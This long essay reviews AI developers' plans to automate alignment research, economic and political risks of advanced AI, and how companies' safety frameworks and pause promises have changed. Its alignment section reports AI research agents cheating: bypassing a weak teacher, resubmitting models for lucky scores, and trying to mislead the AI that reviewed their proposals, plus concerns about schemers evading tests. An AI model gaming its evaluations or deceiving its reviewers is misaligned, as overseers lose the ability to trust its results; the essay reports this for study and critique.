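The MIRI researcher's main objection to the plan is that an AI able to solve alignment might already be able to cause a catastrophe. The plan works only if AI can solve alignment at a lower level of capability than it would need to cause a global catastrophe, with enough room between the two levels to stop and do the work. The researcher points out that nobody knows where either threshold is, how far apart they are, or whether they differ in any meaningful way. The plan is also circular, because until somebody has solved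 alignment, nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably tries to solve it.

Even if S is lower than D, there may not be enough time. Suppose an AI at S needs 12 months to solve alignment, but normal progress would take AI from S to D in 6 months. The developer, and everyone close behind it, would have to slow down enough to gain another 6 months. If S is higher than D, slowing down in between is impossible, because the AI becomes dangerous before it is good enough to help.

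Carlsmith gives a reason to think that S is no higher than D. He expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve alignment for its own successors. So someone would probably have a suitable AI for at least some time before people lost control.

The word "eventually" weakens this argument, because a rogue AI might seize control first and do the research afterwards. Hacking may also need much less insight than alignment. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but it came 20 months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, which shows that AI can develop dangerous skills before it can automate research.

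However, developers could raise threshold D by improving computer security and lower threshold S by training AI specifically for alignment research. AI can also be useful before it can solve the whole problem.

### Smaller tasks that people can check

Leike thinks automated researchers can start with the parts of alignment where progress is measurable, such as how a model behaves when another AI probes it for bad behavior. Carlsmith is also most optimistic about experimental work, because science has a good record of checking it. He would use a lot of automated experimental research to find better ways to check conceptual research, which people often have to evaluate with little besides their own thinking.

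AI already provides some of this help. Leike wrote in January 2026 that Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of models' behavior. In an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. These tools are a substantial benefit, but they are still far from an automated research department.

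Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April on a small version of the supervision problem. A weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people who have to supervise something smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's best possible result − weak teacher)

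If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 90%, training the strong model to 75% closes half the gap, for a share of 0.5. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The result was less useful than that score suggests. The agents' best method reached 0.94 on mathematics problems they hadn't worked on, but only 0.47 on coding, and their second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic used its production systems to try the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model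 to pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified the cases it found.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a task closer to ordinary alignment work. They chose ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to users' tricks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method and write a short paper explaining it. After another AI approved the code, the agent would train the small model for about 30 minutes and receive a score.

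The score was the geometric mean of three to five tests, so a poor result on any one test lowered it sharply. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap to perfect behavior on three tests would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. The best methods scored from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

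The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents found a better method for all seven faults the researchers worked on, taking about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

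The paper, later given the more modest title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, includes a small trial of the plan, in which a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

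This result is impressive, but it was an easy version of the task. The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index. The agent was also directly optimizing its score on the automated audit that produced the 65%, and that audit covered only ten known faults. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is the kind of pressure that worries Pachocki.

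Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts in their main experiment. Mostly the agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight times they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. In its summary of the work, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. It warned that future models might not.

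### Research that nobody can grade

Deciding whether a much more capable system is safe is harder to automate than fixing a known fault, because there is no reliable score to aim for. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. Researchers can't put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important just to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results predict what the system would do if it were in charge.

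Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes in such work to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test.

Agents that share training may also make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each have a 50% chance of exposing a schemer and never flag a model that isn't scheming. If the studies are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, none of them can expose a schemer. If the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming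 is then about 1 in 40, roughly a hundred times higher than a developer would estimate if it treated the studies as independent.

Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard tasks without clear answers, despite concentrating on them for much of 2025. He suggests working around this by having models try many ideas, filter the results and repeat the most interesting experiments. That should catch accidental errors, but repeating an experiment won't reveal a false assumption in its design.

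People who think the plan has gone well so far also have doubts about the next stage. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Ryan Greenblatt said that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that many things start to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce.

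Automated alignment research also has to keep up with automated capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't. The agents could try hundreds of fixes only when each took half an hour to train, and some serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Suppose building the next model and making it safe would each take people a year. If AI speeds up the building fourfold and the safety work twofold, the model is ready after three months, and the developer has to wait another three for the safeguards. Giving the safety work more computing power might shorten the wait, but only if the experiments can run in parallel.

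## Risks to work, political power and human influence during the transition

An AI system that follows its instructions perfectly can still do great harm if someone tells it to replace 5,000 clerks within months or to list everyone who has criticized the president. Solving alignment would not prevent such uses or stop states from racing each other for advantage, and it might not stop people from slowly losing influence over their own societies.

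OpenAI's 2025 statement deals with such harms briefly. Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is the most optimistic account of them by a developer's leader. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much gloomier, and he followed it in June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which is mostly about what governments should do. In September the company's economists published a model of the US economy, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

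| Text | Mechanism | Pace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Rapid change increases inequality and social tension | Transformation begins within a few years of 2025 | Democratic decisions about trade-offs |
| Altman, June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs disappear while wealth grows | Takeoff has begun, but society changes over decades | Solve alignment, then spread access widely |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI replaces human labor in general, and rulers need fewer people | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1–5 years | Progressive taxes, chip controls, limits on government use |
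| Amodei, June 2026 | AI outruns legislatures | Powerful AI in a year or two if trends continue | Income support, new civil liberties laws, a coalition of democracies |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | AI automates knowledge work faster than people change occupations | Three scenarios for 2030 | Outside the model |

### Altman's case that people will adapt

OpenAI's safety statement lists "societal disruption" as a category of risk alongside misuse and misaligned AI. The category includes inequality, social tension and shifts in a society's dominant values, but the statement doesn't mention unemployment. It classes surveillance and propaganda as misuse. OpenAI expects some disruption to be unavoidable and wants societies to decide democratically which trade-offs to accept. Few people would disagree with that, but it gives legislators very little guidance.

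Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but thinks the world will get richer so quickly that governments will be able to consider policies they never could before. He expects people to find new things to do and to want, as they did after the industrial revolution. He also thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI, because they care about other people and not much about machines. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs, and that we might think the same of jobs in the far future.

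In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz replies that nobody can adapt to compete with something sufficiently more capable. A translator can adapt to a better dictionary, but if a program translates as well as she does for a thousandth of the price, she has to find other work, and that helps only if she can do it better than AI. Access to the program doesn't help her much, because her customers have it too.

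Altman's optimism also depends on people being able to cope with the pace of change. He imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month, but expects life during the singularity to feel "impressive but manageable" because progress follows a smooth curve. Smooth overall progress would still be little comfort to a 50-year-old accountant who has to retrain.

His remedy is to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. This order creates a further difficulty, because a company that spends three years aligning a superintelligence before sharing it will be its only owner during that time.

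### Job loss that outruns retraining

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Critics accused him of forgetting how labor markets work, so in January 2026 he explained how they usually work and why he expects AI to disrupt them.

A machine normally takes over part of a job first. If it does 90% of the work, a person can spend all day on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Wages may then rise, provided customers want ten times as much. When machines eventually do the whole job, workers move to another one. In the United States, 90% of people lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants found work in factories and offices.

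Amodei thinks AI differs from earlier technologies in both speed and breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar abilities, so people who lost a job in one field could once move to another. AI may take over all three at once, along with any new jobs that appear. He also observes that AI tends to overtake less able workers before more able ones, and fears that it will create an underclass whom retraining can't help. People have often kept their jobs by doing what machines could not, but AI developers look for such gaps and often close them within months.

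The last argument is less convincing than the others. Amodei describes models as advancing fairly uniformly, but if their abilities stay uneven, as Pachocki expects, there will be some tasks that models can't do well for longer, and people will still have work doing them.

Amodei also considers the argument from comparative advantage, that people can always trade with a more productive partner by specializing in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. He answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person may be more trouble than the person's work is worth. He adds that even if people did find work, the pay might be very low.

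AI could cause high unemployment without permanently reducing the number of jobs. A rough rule is:

share of workers between occupations = share displaced each year × years needed to find new work

If AI displaces 2% of workers a year and each needs six months to find a new occupation, unemployment rises by one percentage point. If it displaces 5% a year and each needs two years, unemployment rises by ten points. Halving the time people need to find a new occupation would reduce the rise as much as halving the rate of displacement.

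The evidence of job losses was still thin in 2026. In January Amodei agreed that AI was probably not yet displacing workers. Researchers at Anthropic said they had laid the groundwork for measuring AI's effects on employment "before meaningful effects have emerged". By June the company was citing US evidence that employment had grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Amodei expected the damage to begin with these workers, but slower growth is much less severe than the loss of half the jobs.

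Dario Amodei's five-year forecast of white-collar job losses runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed. He allowed that long because he expects many companies to adopt AI slowly even after it can do the work, although he also expects start-ups to undercut the slow ones. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in May 2026 that Amodei was changing his message. A month later, he still saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite any efforts to prevent it.

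### Three versions of 2030

Anthropic's economists treat each job as a bundle of tasks. A nurse, for example, triages patients, records their vital signs, orders supplies and bathes those who can't bathe themselves. AI might help with triage and take over record-keeping and ordering, while the nurse would still bathe patients. It might also create new tasks, such as checking how well an AI triages.

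In the modest scenario, AI affects the economy about as much as the internet did. In the substantial scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, though people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself and creates almost no new ones for people. This would probably require recursive self-improvement and rapid adoption. The dollar amounts are calculated from Anthropic's figures for GDP and the share going to workers.

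| Scenario for 2030 | US GDP | Workers' share | Income of workers | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is over $10 trillion larger than in the modest one, but workers as a group get none of the difference. Knowledge workers' pay is more than 10% lower than it would be without AI, while electricians and construction workers earn more. Overall unemployment reaches about 12%. Amodei's 2025 forecast of 10–20% unemployment fits only this scenario, which his company calls extreme.

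The model could easily overestimate growth. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether people can afford to buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other businesses sell less and lay off more people. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the model also omits financial crises, government responses and highly capable robots.

Some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was only a thought experiment. Others thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model can be used to work out what an assumption implies, but not how likely the assumption is.

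### Paying for the transition

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) ties its proposals mainly to the unemployment rate. At around 5%, governments would give people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, top up the wages of people who had to take lower-paid jobs, and offer tax credits to firms that retrained staff instead of dismissing them. At around 10%, unemployment insurance would automatically last longer, and people who had used it up would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support limits on how fast firms may displace workers if they applied to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors.

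Much of the damage to workers might not show up in the unemployment rate, since a lawyer who takes a job at half the pay is still employed. Anthropic recognizes this and wants governments to watch wages and workers' share of national income as well.

Some remedies are slow or unproven. An account that starts with $5,000 and earns 7% a year holds about $6,550 after four years, which won't replace a salary for long. Anthropic admits such accounts can't cushion near-term losses. It also reports that wage insurance got more people into work in the United States, but that the evidence from Canada and Germany was less encouraging.

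Anthropic has pledged $350 million toward solutions, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has a Concept of a Plan*. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and dividing the money among them would give each about $20. The pledge can pay for research, but support on the necessary scale has to come from governments.

Governments may not be ready for this transition. During the pandemic, many US states took months to deliver emergency unemployment benefits because their computer systems were old. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law.

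### Rulers who need fewer people

A dictator today depends on soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom will refuse an order that is cruel enough. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit. A small group could command an army of autonomous drones, pick out dissenters from billions of conversations, and give each citizen a personal AI agent that shapes their opinions over years. It could also ask AI for strategic advice on staying in power.

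Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Next he lists democracies with advanced AI, then less democratic countries with large data centers. He admits that discussing AI companies is awkward for him, and puts them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But powerful AI could help a company build that infrastructure. By June he was writing that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

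Wealth could give a few people political control without any use of force. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk's had passed that amount by January 2026. Amodei thinks AI could produce fortunes in the trillions. By his figures, the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labor, so a company that supplied a quarter of that work at a fifth of the price would take in $3 trillion a year. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. If the economy stops needing most people, they lose a means of political pressure that they have always had alongside the vote.

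For governments, Amodei proposes that courts or a legal review panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that the United States should ban their domestic use. He also wants to stop the authorities from getting around privacy protections by buying people's data from companies, and to give anyone facing a government lawsuit or regulatory action access to AI at least as good as the government's. A legislature could pass most of these proposals before the technology is ready. A government planning to seize power would try to repeal or ignore them, so they would work best where courts are already strong.

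For companies, he suggests more separation of powers and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as an example. But if founders and employees can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz believes, this check depends partly on the people it is supposed to restrain.

### Rivalry between states

Amodei expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. A country with 100 million AI geniuses could assign 10 million each to strategy, making drones and designing weapons, and still have 70 million left. He writes that a rival three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

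Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the machines for making them, and denies both to adversaries. Members would defend each other, coordinate their safety rules and reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the same standards, and he hopes that eventually all of them would. Altman doesn't want superintelligence to be too concentrated in any one country, but he doesn't explain what to do about a hostile country.

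The main problem with the coalition is that countries outside it may see it as a threat. If a three-year lead is decisive, a country about to fall three years behind has a strong reason to race, steal models or sabotage data centers. Offering China membership only if it gives up its system of government is unlikely to reassure its leaders.

Amodei sees a different tension, between building AI carefully and staying ahead of autocracies. In January he argued that chip controls ease this tension by giving democracies a few years' lead, some of which they could use for safety work. For that to work, companies in those democracies would also have to stop racing each other, and Amodei thinks that would require a common legal framework.

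### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that requires neither a dictator nor a disobedient AI. A later version appeared at a machine learning conference as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting experiments. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
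2. People keep them useful partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, the systems depend on people less, and people's deliberate choices lose force as well.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful to people, AI can pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
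5. Losses in one system spread to others. For example, whoever gains economic power can use it to influence laws.
6. People may end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to obtain what they need to live.

Companies now have to pay their staff, and other companies compete to sell those workers food, housing and holidays. If automated companies earned most of their money by selling chips, electricity and software to each other, they would have less reason to make anything for people.

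A state likewise needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so even an unpleasant government has some interest in keeping them healthy and educated. A government that got its revenue from a few AI companies and used AI as its civil service and army could neglect schools and still be rich and secure.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for each other, a harmful idea could spread even if the people who believed it fared badly.

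This makes a gradual transition dangerous in its own way. OpenAI wanted one because it would give people time to notice problems and adapt. But suppose a tax office replaces the staff who hear appeals with an AI system that is faster and makes fewer mistakes. Taxpayers are pleased, other offices copy it, and 15 years later no official understands the rules well enough to overrule a decision. No incident like the attack on Hugging Face has alarmed anyone, and society has adapted at each step by handing more decisions to AI.

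Anthropic's figures suggest that the process would still be far from complete in 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, workers would receive 45% of national income, so businesses would still want them as customers and governments would still want their taxes. It is hard to guess how much longer that would last in an economy growing by 15% a year.

### Whether voters and owners could stop it

Voters could respond by taxing the winners. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, transferring about 27% of capital owners' income to workers would restore workers' share of income to 60%, if the tax didn't slow growth. This would give workers about $6.6 trillion more a year than they would have in that scenario without the transfer. Amodei supports progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they don't back a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

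Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden to the state. People would have an income because the government chose to pay it, at a time when the government needed them less. A worker whose employer cuts her wages can threaten to leave, but someone living on a public payment has no equivalent threat. Recipients could still vote, but if the government ignored the election, a general strike would achieve nothing.

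Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that corrects them, such as societies reflecting on what is happening to them and people organizing, protesting and refusing. Jedlička borrows historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

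The objection that people will resist has some support in current events. Amodei describes a remarkable public backlash against unregulated AI, and thinks hostility to data centers is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. Kulveit and colleagues also leave room for resistance, and suggest measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting how much AI systems can gain, and strengthening people's control over important institutions. But resistance may not succeed, and a country that keeps humans in charge of its economy may fall behind one that doesn't.

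Resistance could also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing, workers who believe that AI will soon do everything might stop training for jobs that would still have existed.

Voters are much more likely to succeed if they act while the economy still depends on them. In June 2026, Amodei thought that policymakers were unusually open to action but that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

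The other possible safeguard is ownership. Even if nobody needs human workers, human shareholders could own the companies and direct them to serve people. Kulveit and colleagues think owners might lose power too. For example, a fund manager who insists on understanding every decision may earn less than a rival who lets AI decide, and lose her investors. After some years, the remaining owners would be those who had stopped interfering. The value of their shares would also depend on the state's willingness to enforce their property rights.

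Even if owners kept control, most people might have very little influence, because a few families would hold most of the shares. Anthropic's investment accounts would spread the income more widely, but a citizen with a few hundred dollars in an AI company has practically no say in what it does unless millions of small shareholders vote together.

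## Promises to stop, and whether they have been kept

If voters and shareholders can't easily restrain AI companies, a lot depends on whether the companies restrain themselves. Their most specific promises are the conditional ones in their safety frameworks. For example, if a model could guide a chemistry graduate through making a nerve agent, the company would have to be able to block such requests before selling access to the model.

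A company can weaken a promise to stop without breaking it. It can raise the threshold for stopping, change the test, accept weaker safeguards, or replace "we will stop" with "we will consider stopping".

### What the frameworks promise

Under its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated medium or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was high or lower. The April 2025 version instead requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with High capability, and during development if the capability is Critical. In AI research, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can do the research entirely by itself, or if it keeps producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024.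 If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified the safeguards it needed.

The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the danger. These conditions are worth having, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

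Google DeepMind kept more discretion over whether to stop. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development or adopt additional protocols. The February 2025 version said only that its response "may involve" a pause. The September 2025 version has thresholds for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress and for AI that can do the work of a whole research team. But the company describes its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

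Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, more firmly commits the company to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk if it can't reduce that risk. However, the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and counts only dangers that the model would "uniquely" enable. If a rival recklessly released a model that enabled the same danger, Meta's model could therefore receive a lower risk rating.

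xAI's August 2025 framework is unusual in setting numerical targets. One is that a model should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. That is easy to check, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had published no comparable framework by the end of 2025, so there was no promise for anyone to check.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

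Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop and then withdrew it. In its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the company said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

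Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. In October 2024 it extended the time between full assessments from three months to six. It also turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing but no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In May 2025, eight days before it first put its next level of security into force, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to stop. Anthropic argued that the dangers in question didn't depend much on such people stealing a model. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

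On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Two weeks earlier, the company had written that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the stricter recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no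 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards. Anthropic would then delay until its own were at least as good.

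Neither promise covers the situation that seems most likely. Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous model, a careful rival is three months behind, and a careless rival is four months behind. Neither promise obliges Anthropic to wait, because it has no significant lead and not all its competitors are safe. For cases outside the two promises, the policy says only that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing".

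If several companies each allow themselves weaker safeguards when another company's are weaker, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone. Anthropic says it wants to avoid this outcome. Agreed limits would prevent it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic to Pachocki's proposal for such limits.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it announced this revision openly. But people valued the promise to stop because they expected it to hold when stopping became difficult. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals continued, "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether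 it would keep it.

A company that knows it won't keep a promise should say so, and the new policy also adds requirements that Anthropic publish regular risk reports and seek outside reviews of them. The earlier promises may also have had an effect outside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, credits frameworks like this one with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

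### One threshold, from evaluation to decision

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, for example, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two such years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain.

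By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of individual research tasks had become too easy to be informative, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said the threshold had not been met but that it was "less confident" of this than before, SiliconANGLE reported. Evaluators now have to combine many weaker pieces of evidence. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) studied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests over ten working days.

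*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speedup of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15. However, Mowshowitz gives the confidence interval for METR's later overall estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3, and measurements that uncertain can't show whether the true speedup was above or below 2.

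Anthropic was also still deciding what the threshold meant. In April it clarified that the threshold was double the pace of AI progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. On July 8 it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, because progress might then continue at the same rate. Both changes are reasonable, and the company conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". But the second came one week before the date on which METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

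Anthropic announced its final decision in a securities filing. On November 2 it had told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though this was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expected progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

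Using forecasts is sensible, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is months old. But forecasts also make the decision harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share after the company's redactions.

The 2025 promise required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before training or deploying a model with this ability. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, attempt ambitious security research, examine its models' alignment systematically, and report on the results. It has to delay only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), adds that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial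 human oversight, which is weaker than a promise not to, and that it was considering changing the policy to protect human control.

Anthropic's own people make the decisions at every stage. A Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff approves the relevant development and deployment decisions and settles questions about what the policy means. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

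### Whether OpenAI should now be helping a rival

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Anthropic might meet that condition now. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI could arrive in a year or two if trends continued, and OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, the Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical, such as fixing roofs, and an AI that could do any job on a computer might still be unable to do it.

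It is less clear that Anthropic has come close to AGI "before" OpenAI. OpenAI's Charter doesn't cover the case where two companies each have a 60% chance of success within two years. Whether Anthropic is safety-conscious is also disputed, including by people who have worked there.

OpenAI would decide whether the condition had been met, because the Charter gives no outsider that power. The details depend on "case-by-case agreements", so the other company would also have to agree to them. Such an agreement was easier to imagine in 2018, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit laboratory. Anthropic finished its first day of trading in November 2026 with a market value of $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Competition authorities would probably question a proposal by its largest competitor to stop competing with it.

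Altman's April 2026 principles omit the clause and, as Euronews observed, instead describe OpenAI as "a much larger force in the world". The omission doesn't formally cancel the promise, but a company that meant to keep it would probably have explained by now how it judges whether a rival qualifies.

### Grades and outside reviews

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies' safety practices in six areas, using public documents and survey answers that the institute had collected on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. In existential safety, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling the systems it is trying to build, no company got more than a D, for the second edition in a row.

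The grades are judgments rather than measurements, and the institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI. This edition also came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy. But the low grades for existential safety agree with what some of the companies' own researchers have said, including Hubinger's view that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Reviews of a single company can be more detailed. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published another METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based only on the company's internal report.

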